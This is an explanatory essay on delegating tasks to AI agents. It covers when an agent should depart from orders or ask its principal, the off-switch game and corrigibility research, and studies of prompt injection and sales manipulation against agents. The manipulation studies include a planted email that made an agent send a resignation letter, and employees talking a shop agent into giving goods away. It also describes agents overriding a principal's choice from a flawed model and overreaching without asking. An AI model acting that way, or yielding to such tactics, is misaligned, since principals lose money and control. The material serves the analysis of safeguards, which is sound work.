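Milli and colleagues studied robots that infer what a person wants from her orders. They proved that if the robot's model of her is right, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and strictly better if she sometimes makes mistakes. Fifty orders together show fairly clearly what she wants, even though any one of them may be a mistake. The worse her orders are, the more the robot can eventually gain by departing from them, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

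The result changes when the robot's model leaves out something the person instructing it cares about. In simulations with ten actions and ten features that mattered, a robot that didn't know about some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

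Suppose Maya's agent thinks that she cares only about low cost and quick work, and she asks it to hire a plumber who is more expensive and slower than another. No weighting of cost and speed can explain her choice, so the agent concludes that she has made a mistake and hires the other plumber. In fact, she chose the first one because he is patient with her elderly tenant, and the agent was confident only because its model of her preferences didn't include that reason.

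Milli and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a robot's model is missing something. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulations, and tests whether its model can explain each order separately. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. A robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

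The rules for changed circumstances fit these results quite well. An agent who must contact the principal if possible may learn the reason that the agent's model lacks. The robot in the paper can't ask, so it can only obey or disobey. Section 47 also limits the exception to substantial losses, where the agent's model is likely to be right. Almost everyone wants to avoid a flooded flat, but people have many reasons to prefer one insurer or tenant to another.

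Swiss law also gives the agent a financial reason not to be overconfident, because the agent must pay for a departure that the principal wouldn't have approved. An AI system can't pay, so it needs another safeguard, such as a spending limit on its card or a developer who is liable for the damage.

The results only partly support *Philipp*. A bank sees the amount and the payee but knows little about why a customer wants to pay, so its model of her lacks many features, and a robot in that position should mostly obey. But Milli and colleagues assume that the person's mistakes are random. A fraudster biases every order in the same direction, and a robot that learned from Mrs Philipp's orders in March 2018 might have concluded that she valued sending money to the Emirates. Seeing more of her orders wouldn't have corrected this. The bank needed information from someone else, which it got from the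 police on 16 March.

Language models have learned about far more human concerns than the ten features in these simulations, so they may be less likely to mistake an unusual order for an error. They can still lack private facts, such as what Maya's tenant is like. She could adapt the check by having a new agent follow all her clear orders for the first month, except in emergencies, and list the ones it would have changed. If she can explain most of the orders on the list, the agent doesn't yet know her well enough to depart from them.

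## Deciding when the agent should ask

The robots that Milli and colleagues simulated could only obey or disobey, but Maya's agent can also ask her. Asking takes some of her time, and it helps only if she would notice a problem with what the agent proposes.

### A rule for asking

Suppose the agent is about to hire a decorator. There is a 10% chance that he is the wrong choice for a reason the agent doesn't know, and hiring him would then cost Maya £200. Reading and answering a question takes £3 worth of her time. The agent should ask if

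chance of a wrong action × its cost × chance that she catches it > cost of asking.

The first two terms multiply to £20. Asking therefore saves Maya an average of £20 if she always catches the mistake, £10 if she catches half of such mistakes, and £2 if she catches one in ten. Since asking costs £3, it is worthwhile only if she catches more than 15% of them. The third term is easy to forget because a request for approval looks like a safeguard even when the principal approves everything.

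Maya may also turn down a good proposal. Suppose the decorator is worth £50 to her when he is the right choice, and she rejects one good proposal in ten. That costs her 0.9 × 0.1 × £50 = £4.50 on average. If she catches half of the bad proposals, her gain from asking falls to £10 − £4.50 − £3 = £2.50.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general rule. The agent lists what the user might want, assigns a probability to each possibility and works out the value of the best action it could take now. For each question it might ask, it considers every possible answer, revises the probabilities to fit that answer and works out the value of the best action it would then take. The question's value is the average improvement over acting now. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result. It acts once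 no question's value exceeds its penalty.

On this account, a question is worthless if every answer would lead to the same action. The general rule also applies when the agent wouldn't act without asking. When the tourists offered £600 for a fortnight, the agent thought it equally likely that Maya would welcome them or that the let would cost her £5,000. If it can't ask, it should refuse, which already avoids the £5,000 loss. Asking adds a 50% chance of earning her the £600, so the question is worth up to £300.

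Many AI systems use a cruder rule and ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 95%, an agent would ask about a £5 light bulb as readily as about a £5,000 roof. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. Their method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also measures a question's value by how much the answer would improve the result, rather than by how much uncertainty it would remove.

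Dong and colleagues' method relies on a language model's estimate of what the user might want. If the model estimates a zero chance of a mistake, the agent won't ask, and the agents in AM-Bench had no cue to ask about limits that nobody had mentioned.

### Mistakes the agent can undo and answers that take time

The £200 loss assumes that nobody can undo the mistake. If Maya could cancel the decorator the next day for £15, a 10% risk would cost her only £1.50 on average, so asking her first wouldn't be worth £3 even if she caught every mistake. If there is only an 80% chance that somebody notices in time to cancel, the average cost of a mistake is 0.8 × £15 + 0.2 × £200 = £52. Asking first is then worth £3 only if Maya has more than a 58% chance of catching the mistake when asked.

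Most of what AI agents do seems to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions that outside customers' software took with Claude were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. An agent that asked only about those would interrupt someone once in about 125 actions. However, almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version easily. An agent letting a flat would probably need to ask more often, because more of its actions would be binding, such as signing a lease.

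Delay adds to the cost of asking. Maya loses about £40 of rent for each day the flat is empty. A question about an applicant that takes her a day to answer therefore costs £43. If the risk of a mistake is 10%, asking is worthwhile only when the mistake would cost more than £430, even if she always catches it. A bad tenant could easily cost that much, but the wrong choice of letting website probably wouldn't.

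Waiting for an answer delays an agent less if it has other work to do. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several AI agents that rely on one busy person for answers. An agent that is missing a fact can search old records for it, do work that doesn't depend on it, or send the person a question. After asking, it can keep searching and working, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

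Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Maya's emails mention the boiler warranty, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the message if it exists. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance drops to 21%, then 14%, then 8%, and at some point it makes more sense to ask her. Wang and colleagues found that an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the person can answer in the meantime.

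They also proved that no rule that considers each task separately is always best, because a question about one task delays the others. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask. These results assume that the person's answers are always right and that the agents know all the probabilities, including how likely a search is to succeed.

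The model includes separate costs for the interruption and the answer, which is a reason to save questions up. If £2.50 of Maya's £3 is for the interruption and 50p is for the answer, six separate questions cost her £18, while one message with all six costs £5.50. Timing also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a 2004 experiment by Adamczyk and Bailey, who found that people's results on a task depended on when they were interrupted.

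### The off-switch game

An agent whose only goal is to finish its task has a reason not to ask, because the principal might say no. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a machine would choose to let a person stop it.

In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a human. The robot wants whatever is best for her, but it doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it act or switches it off. A human who decides well lets it act only when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero. Without her, the robot can get at most E[*U*], the plain average, or zero if that average is negative. The gain from waiting is therefore

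Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good or might be bad.

The same formula applies to the decorator. There is a 90% chance that he is worth £50 to Maya and a 10% chance that he costs her £200, so hiring him at once is worth £45 − £20 = £25. If Maya makes the decision, and makes it well, she stops the bad hire and the proposal is worth £45. The £20 gain matches the asking rule's result for a perfect check before subtracting the cost of the question.

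The robot defers because it is unsure what she wants and trusts her to choose well. If it were certain what she wanted, it would gain nothing by waiting, and it would expect to lose something if she might make a mistake. If Maya decided by tossing a coin, leaving the choice to her would be worth only £12.50, so the agent should hire the decorator without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows where to go and the child can't judge its driving, so giving her an off switch would be irresponsible.

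For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and her choices follow the true value closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. Making a robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem, because it then can't tell which actions are worth proposing.

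Under this argument, Maya's control depends on her agent's opinion of her judgment. If the agent thinks she decides badly, it has a reason not to ask her, and it may be wrong about her. This is a good reason to require the agent to ask some questions even when it calculates that asking isn't worthwhile.

Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) shows how much the result depends on its assumptions by extending the game to many rounds. If a person responds to a bad first proposal by telling the robot to shut off, the robot would do better to stay on and suggest something else. Letting the person say "wait" as well as "off" solves this. Freedman and Gleave also point out that people find long plans hard to judge, which gives the robot more reason to ignore their answers. Short proposals are easier to judge, but there are many more of them, and a household robot that asked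 before picking up each mug would be safe but practically useless.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not value learning what people want, or might not be certain that deferring would reveal their real preferences.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. In Garber, Subramani and colleagues' *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an agent has code that should delete some files. Only the agent knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, and only the human knows which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the payoffs from running the code:

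| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **She has the old version** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **She has the new version** | −1 | +5 |

When the agent can't tell her which code it has and always asks, she should say yes only if she has the new version, and the average payoff is 1. If the agent instead runs old code without asking, which does little harm at worst, and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So an agent that wants exactly what she wants may still be right not to ask. If it could tell her which code it had, she could decide every case correctly, and the average would be 2.

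Maya's agent should therefore send her what it knows along with the question. She is more likely to spot a problem if she sees the decorator's quote, his reviews and the other candidates than if the agent only asks, "May I hire this decorator?" But Garber and colleagues show that giving the human somewhat more information, or a limited way to communicate, sometimes makes it best for the agent to defer less often.

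### How often people catch mistakes

Researchers have measured the third term of the asking rule for people who supervise AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused commands from a coding agent. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when that command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

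If Maya were like these testers, asking about the decorator would save her £2.72 on average, slightly less than the £3 it costs. It would save her £3.40 early on but only £1 after 50 questions. If the earlier requests caused the decline, every needless question also makes the next important one less useful, so asking costs more than the value of the time it takes.

An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was explaining why it had made the check the default. Testers may also care less about a practice environment than about their own files. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that people can't stay alert through constant requests, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

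People seem to examine plans more closely than requests for single actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for a single action but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Plans may contain more mistakes, or users may reject them over matters of taste, so the gap doesn't measure how many mistakes users catch. Still, it suggests that Maya would give more thought to one plan for redecorating the flat than to thirty separate requests to buy paint and brushes.

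### When people write their own rules

A principal could avoid many of the agent's questions by answering them in advance. In August 2026, Ting Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026). Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

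One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. A third group first set four standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How the group made decisions | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
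|---|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Automated review first | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Standing rules first | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan found that the people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

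The rules themselves did little harm, because most of them just told the agent to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through, people approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically. None of the day's tasks needed private data, so "never" would have been an easy choice for it, but 23 of 35 people still chose "ask".

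This may be because people want to keep the final say. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about everyday uses of AI agents. Participants often wrote that they wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept some oversight or the final decision. "Ask" seems to offer that, but it protects people only if they refuse what they don't want.

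Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't call for it. All 31 people whose rules led the assistant to ask about phoning the airport to confirm a flight said yes, perhaps because they were glad of the suggestion. But Yan had also asked participants beforehand about examples of the same actions. In 56 cases, the assistant requested approval for an action after the participant had answered "never" about it, and participants approved 24 of these requests. Those approvals are harder to explain as considered preferences.

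The design has other limits. The day was short and scripted, and nobody stood to lose real money or messages. The four categories were broad, so a rule such as "never spend money" would also have stopped a taxi the user needed. The experiment can't isolate the effect of writing rules, since the three groups differed in several ways at once. It also doesn't test how well an automated check blocks overreach by itself, because the AI model passed all seven overreach actions to the user. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. Without them, the differences were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 people remained in that group.

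Standing rules might work better if they were narrower. Yan suggests turning repeated approvals into a specific rule, such as permission to message one person. For actions the user can reverse, he suggests a short countdown during which she can cancel, or a chance to undo them afterwards.

### Complaints about too little and too much asking

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) found that Reddit complaints about agents asking too little outnumbered complaints about agents asking too much by more than three to one. They collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, used a language model to find complaints about how an agent had carried out a task, and sorted 6,623 of these complaints into 23 kinds of failure. The agent had done something consequential without asking in 276 of them (4.2%), and had asked when it should have carried on in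 81 (1.2%).

This doesn't mean that agents ask too little three times as often as they ask too much, because nobody knows how many tasks the posts are drawn from, and people choose what to post. They are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about a needless question, which takes a few seconds to answer and is soon forgotten. Suppose agents ask 1,000 needless questions and fail to ask 20 necessary ones. If users complain about 1% of the needless questions and half of the failures to ask, each mistake produces ten complaints, even though needless questions are 50 times as common.

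Mittal and colleagues compared their counts of Reddit complaints with the experience of 73 regular users of AI agents. The number of complaints about a failure had almost no relation to how many of these users had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). For example, excessive flattery and apology made up 1.3% of the complaints, but 13 of the 16 users asked about it had experienced it.

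The same users rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale. They thought failing to ask was more serious and hard to notice. This supports the asking rule's emphasis on the consequences of a mistake and gives developers a reason to accept several needless questions to catch one serious mistake.

### How often agents pause and people step in

Usage records avoid some of the problems with complaints because they include sessions where nothing went wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic reported on 500,000 pauses by Claude Code and 500,000 interruptions by its users. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

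| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing facts or corrections | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
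| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

Nearly a third of the interruptions gave the agent information it lacked or had got wrong, so it may have missed some chances to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The evidence is limited because Claude itself classified the reasons for the interruptions, and the records come from one company's programming tool.

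New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the agent about ten times. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. This fits the asking rule, since they no longer give their attention to steps that are almost always fine.

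Maya can't supervise her agent this way from abroad. She won't see a mistake as it happens, so she depends more on the agent to ask. Agents in AuthorizationBench overreached less in runs where they consulted the user. She could add to the last line of her grant: "When you ask, tell me the price, the alternatives and when you need an answer. If I don't reply in time, choose whatever is easiest to reverse. Save questions that can wait for one message on Sunday."

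## Protecting the agent from manipulation by others

A roofer rings Maya's agent. He says he was working next door and saw that her roof is about to leak, and he offers to repair it for £4,800 if the agent pays today. He may be honest, or he may be telling every owner in the street the same story.

Maya could prepare for him by writing precise instructions, such as a spending limit, or by choosing an agent with the judgment to recognize his deception. Good judgment makes him less likely to get anything, whereas a limit only reduces how much he can get. The limit is still more dependable against outsiders, but only if something other than the agent enforces it, because someone who can fool the agent about a roof can often fool it about the limit too.

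### An agent with nothing to concede

Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain from having less freedom. One of his examples is an agent who can't change their instructions. If the other side knows this, it has no reason to press the agent for a better offer.

Suppose a plumber would do a job for as little as £300, and the job is worth £500 to Maya. An agent who may pay up to £500 might settle at £400 with most plumbers and at £500 with a pushy one. If the agent may pay no more than £350 and can't reach Maya, the plumber has to choose between £350 and no job.

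The tactic works only if the plumber believes that the order exists, and it can lose Maya the deal if his real minimum is higher, say £380. She gains £150 from the job at £350 and £100 at £400, so the fixed order is better than an agent who usually settles at £400 only if plumbers accept £350 more than two-thirds of the time. The agent should also keep any higher limit private, because a contractor who learns that the agent can spend £500 without asking has a good reason to quote £495.

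Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explained why people lobby those who have discretion in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations* (1988). When a manager can choose who gets a promotion or a budget, employees spend time trying to win the manager over instead of working. The firm loses that time even if the manager chooses well, so it may do better to limit the manager's discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to the employees and little to the firm. For example, an airline that assigns routes to its cabin crew by seniority gives them no reason to lobby for better routes.

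By the same reasoning, a lower spending limit can deter people who want Maya's money from manipulating the agent. Suppose a dishonest contractor has a 20% chance of talking the agent into paying £400 too much, and the attempt takes £50 worth of his time. He tries, because his expected gain of £80 is more than his time is worth. If a lower limit caps the overcharge at £200, his expected gain falls to £40 and he doesn't bother.

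OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) warns users not to give its browser agent requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. An agent with a specific task can more easily recognise that forwarding someone's tax documents isn't part of it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* repeats the advice and suggests giving the agent access only to the data it needs.

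OpenAI accepts that specific requests don't eliminate the risk. In its own demonstration, a user asked the agent only to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent read a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI had found this attack with an automated attacker, and then trained the agent to resist similar ones.

### False facts and forged approvals

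A precise order specifies what the agent should do if certain facts are true, but it doesn't help the agent find out whether they are. Suppose Maya writes, "Pay at once for any urgent repair that a qualified tradesman recommends." The roofer can get paid by showing a fake certificate and pretending the repair is urgent. An agent who doubted him would have to break the order to refuse, so the precision helps the roofer. Similarly, "pay anything I have approved in writing" lets anyone who can forge Maya's approval spend as much as she could.

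To resist manipulation, the agent needs to judge evidence well. It might notice that Maya has never written from that email address, or that nobody working next door could have seen the damaged side of her roof.

Recent tests of AI agents suggest that manipulation is harder to resist when it stays close to the task. *AgentDojo* is a standard set of test tasks with text planted for the agent to find. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares the usual attacks, which pursue a fixed goal chosen by the attacker, with attacks that aim for a wrong result close to what the user asked for. Its figures cover only cases where the agent reached the planted text.

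| Model | Usual attack, one attempt | Close to the task, one attempt | Close to the task, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% | 32.2% |

Attackers succeeded much less often when the result they wanted was close to the task but harmful, not merely incorrect. They succeeded in 1.4% to 4.2% of single attempts on these four models. The agents seem to have been better at recognising harm than wrong answers. Attacks that stay close to the task are a problem for the advice to give specific tasks, because a specific task mainly helps an agent reject requests that don't belong to it. For example, Maya told her agent to keep the flat in repair, so the roofer's offer of a repair falls within the task.

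### Limits that the agent can't lift

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Customers may tell her that an earlier refund never arrived, or threaten her. Her employer gives her rules but expects some customers to mislead her anyway, so separate software caps the refunds she can give and flags suspicious emails. This limits how much money the employer can lose to a lie, even if it doesn't know which customers are lying.

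OpenAI takes this approach because successful attacks increasingly resemble ordinary deception. In one example, an email about a company restructuring mixed routine tasks with a request to send an employee's details to an outside address, and claimed that the assistant had full authorization. In a 2025 test on ChatGPT, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for research on the day's emails. Filters that scan incoming text usually miss such attacks because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, and the filters often lack the necessary context.

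An attacker has to reach the agent and get it to do something harmful, so a designer can intervene at either point. ChatGPT has a safeguard at the second point. When software detects that the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation.

Maya's £500 limit protects her better if her bank enforces it on the payment card than if it is only in the agent's instructions. The roofer can tell the agent that this job is an exception, or that Maya has raised the limit, but he has to persuade Maya or the bank to get past the card limit. But the bank can check only simple things such as the amount, the date and the payee. It will let through £450 for a repair that the flat doesn't need, so the agent still has to judge whether the work is worth doing.

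### How manipulation lowers the best ceiling

The risk of manipulation also affects where Maya should set the limit. The calculation below illustrates this but is not a published result. It extends the standard case for repairs, in which the agent prefers to spend *b* more than Maya would want and the best limit is 1 − *b*.

Now suppose that, with probability *m*, someone manipulates the agent into spending the whole ceiling *c*, whatever the job needs. Maya's loss is still the square of the error, so

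expected loss = (1 − *m*)[*cb*² − (2/3)*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³/3] + *m*[*c*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.

The first bracket is the old loss under a ceiling, and the second part is the average loss when the agent always spends *c*. Raising the ceiling slightly adds to overspending, at a rate of *b*² in ordinary cases and *c*² in manipulated ones. It also reduces underspending on large jobs, at a rate of (1 − *c*)² in both. The best ceiling balances these effects:

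(1 − *m*)*b*² + *mc*² = (1 − *c*)².

The table uses a bias of £100 (*b* = 0.1). Paying a fixed £500 for every job would give a loss of 0.083, assuming nobody could manipulate that amount.

| Chance of manipulation *m* | Best ceiling | Loss if the ceiling stays at £900 | Loss with the best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £900 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 1% | £868 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 5% | £797 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
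| 20% | £682 | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| 50% | £582 | 0.126 | 0.060 |

When the chance of manipulation is 20%, the best ceiling falls from £900 to about £680, which cuts the loss by a third. When the chance is 1%, Maya gains almost nothing by changing the ceiling. If she left it at £900, she would be better off with a fixed £500 once the chance passed 32%. If she adjusted the ceiling to the chance of manipulation, it would do better than the fixed amount unless someone manipulated the agent every time.

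In this example, better judgment reduces the loss about as much as a lower ceiling does. Cutting the chance of manipulation from 20% to 10% while keeping the £900 ceiling gives a loss of 0.032. Maya does best by combining the two, with a ceiling of about £746 and a loss of 0.025.

The conclusion depends on the ceiling being enforced. If a manipulated agent ignores it and spends £1,000, lowering the ceiling restricts the agent only when it is behaving properly, so the best ceiling goes back to £900. At a 20% chance of manipulation, the loss would be 0.074 with a £900 ceiling and 0.080 with a £682 ceiling. An owner who can't enforce a ceiling therefore shouldn't lower it for fear of manipulation.

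The best ceiling also depends on other assumptions. If spending too little is four times as bad as spending too much, perhaps because small leaks become large ones, the best ceiling at a 20% chance of manipulation is about £813. If a high ceiling attracts more dishonest contractors, as Milgrom and Roberts's argument implies, *m* rises with *c* and the best ceiling is lower than the formula gives. A ceiling doesn't help against someone who wants the agent to spend too little, such as a neighbour who invents reasons to avoid scaffolding.

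### How often planted text still works

To choose *m*, Maya needs to know how often someone tries to manipulate the agent and how often they succeed. Most of the evidence is about how often they succeed, and most of it concerns prompt injection.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that an automated attacker succeeded far more often than people had, but rarely against Claude Opus 4.5.

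Repeated attempts help attackers, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of working, they would have reached that rate after eight. The model apparently resisted some attacks almost every time and gave way to others quickly. Safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the attacks never worked.

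Later models have done much better on such tests. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The result of zero in 129 doesn't prove immunity, because if the true rate were 2%, a test of that size would still produce no successes about 7% of the time.

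Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model is much less likely than other recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given. In OpenAI's October figures, reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on resisting direct injections and 97.13% on resisting indirect ones, which arrive in outside material that the agent reads.

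These tests differ too much to rank their scores, and the results depend heavily on the type of attack. Opus 5 gave way in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test, but in 7.5% after three attempts when the attack stayed close to the task. A developer's low score therefore shows that the usual attacks now mostly fail, which is progress, but it doesn't show that the agent would resist a different kind of attack, such as the one from Maya's roofer.

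If one contractor in ten tries to mislead the agent and one attempt in ten succeeds, *m* is 1%, and Maya can leave her ceiling almost unchanged. But deception is only part of the problem, because the agents in AuthorizationBench overreached more often under everyday pressure than when they encountered malicious texts.

### Fake reviews and fast replies

Contractors can also mislead an agent with ordinary sales tactics. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated two markets, one for Mexican restaurants and one for contractors, in which AI agents bought from other AI agents that represented businesses. Each customer wanted particular items or services at a good price, and some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions.

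Three of the tactics would be familiar to human shoppers: fake credentials, invented popularity and reviews, and alarming claims about competitors. The other two were prompt injections, a basic one that promoted the business and a stronger one that described a made-up emergency at its rivals. The researchers measured how many of the three possible payments went to the dishonest businesses.

| Buyer's model | Sales tactics | Prompt injection |
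|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version among restaurants |
| GPT-4o | Increased payments | Often captured every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Increased payments, especially fake credentials and popularity | Often captured every payment |

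The table covers models from 2025, so it is better evidence that models differ than it is of how a current agent would behave. The results also suggest that models that resist false claims tend to resist planted commands, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was weaker against commands.

An agent can resist all these tactics and still be easy to exploit. In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues found that every model chose the first proposal it received 60% to 100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, chose it every time in some conditions. This does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but a contractor who knew about the habit could exploit it without lying, by sending a high quote within seconds.

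Telling the agent to avoid a bias doesn't always work. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed AI shoppers a page of eight products in random positions. All three main models preferred the top row, and an instruction to ignore position didn't significantly reduce the effect. Yet the newest models in the study hardly ever failed when the user set a budget or named a colour or brand. Precise instructions worked for criteria the agent could check, but they didn't remove the effect of position on how it compared products.

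Sellers can use such preferences too. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite a product's description to appeal to AI shoppers, the product's share of sales rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on which AI model was shopping.

Maya could counter the agent's tendency to favor the first offer by requiring three quotes before it chooses. This rule is easier to check than an instruction to be fair, and it makes the agent wait for slower contractors. She could also have software shuffle the quotes before the agent sees them.

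### What helped an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which an AI agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling goods at a loss. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs then gave it newer models, better tools, stricter procedures and an AI supervisor. Loss-making weeks mostly stopped, but the changes overlapped, so the experiment can't show exactly how much each one contributed.

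After Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7, Claudius became much better at honest business, such as finding goods and setting profitable prices, but it was still easy to mislead. When an employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the new supervisor, Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then confused choosing a name with choosing a boss, and announced that a member of staff was now chief executive.

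Anthropic counts procedures among the most effective changes. Claudius had to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery estimates. Its stock system also showed what each item had cost, and it could collect payment before ordering. These steps gave it facts to check customers' claims against. Claudius still couldn't pay for goods itself, so a person had to make every purchase.

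The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, was less effective than its title suggested. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the business may have made money despite Seymour. Both agents ran on the same model, so Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

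The Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried both versions in late 2025, according to Joanna Stern's account, carried in To Vima. The first version used Sonnet 3.7 and served nearly 70 journalists. One journalist sent more than 140 messages before persuading it to give its goods away for a day. Another cited a fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also approved a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

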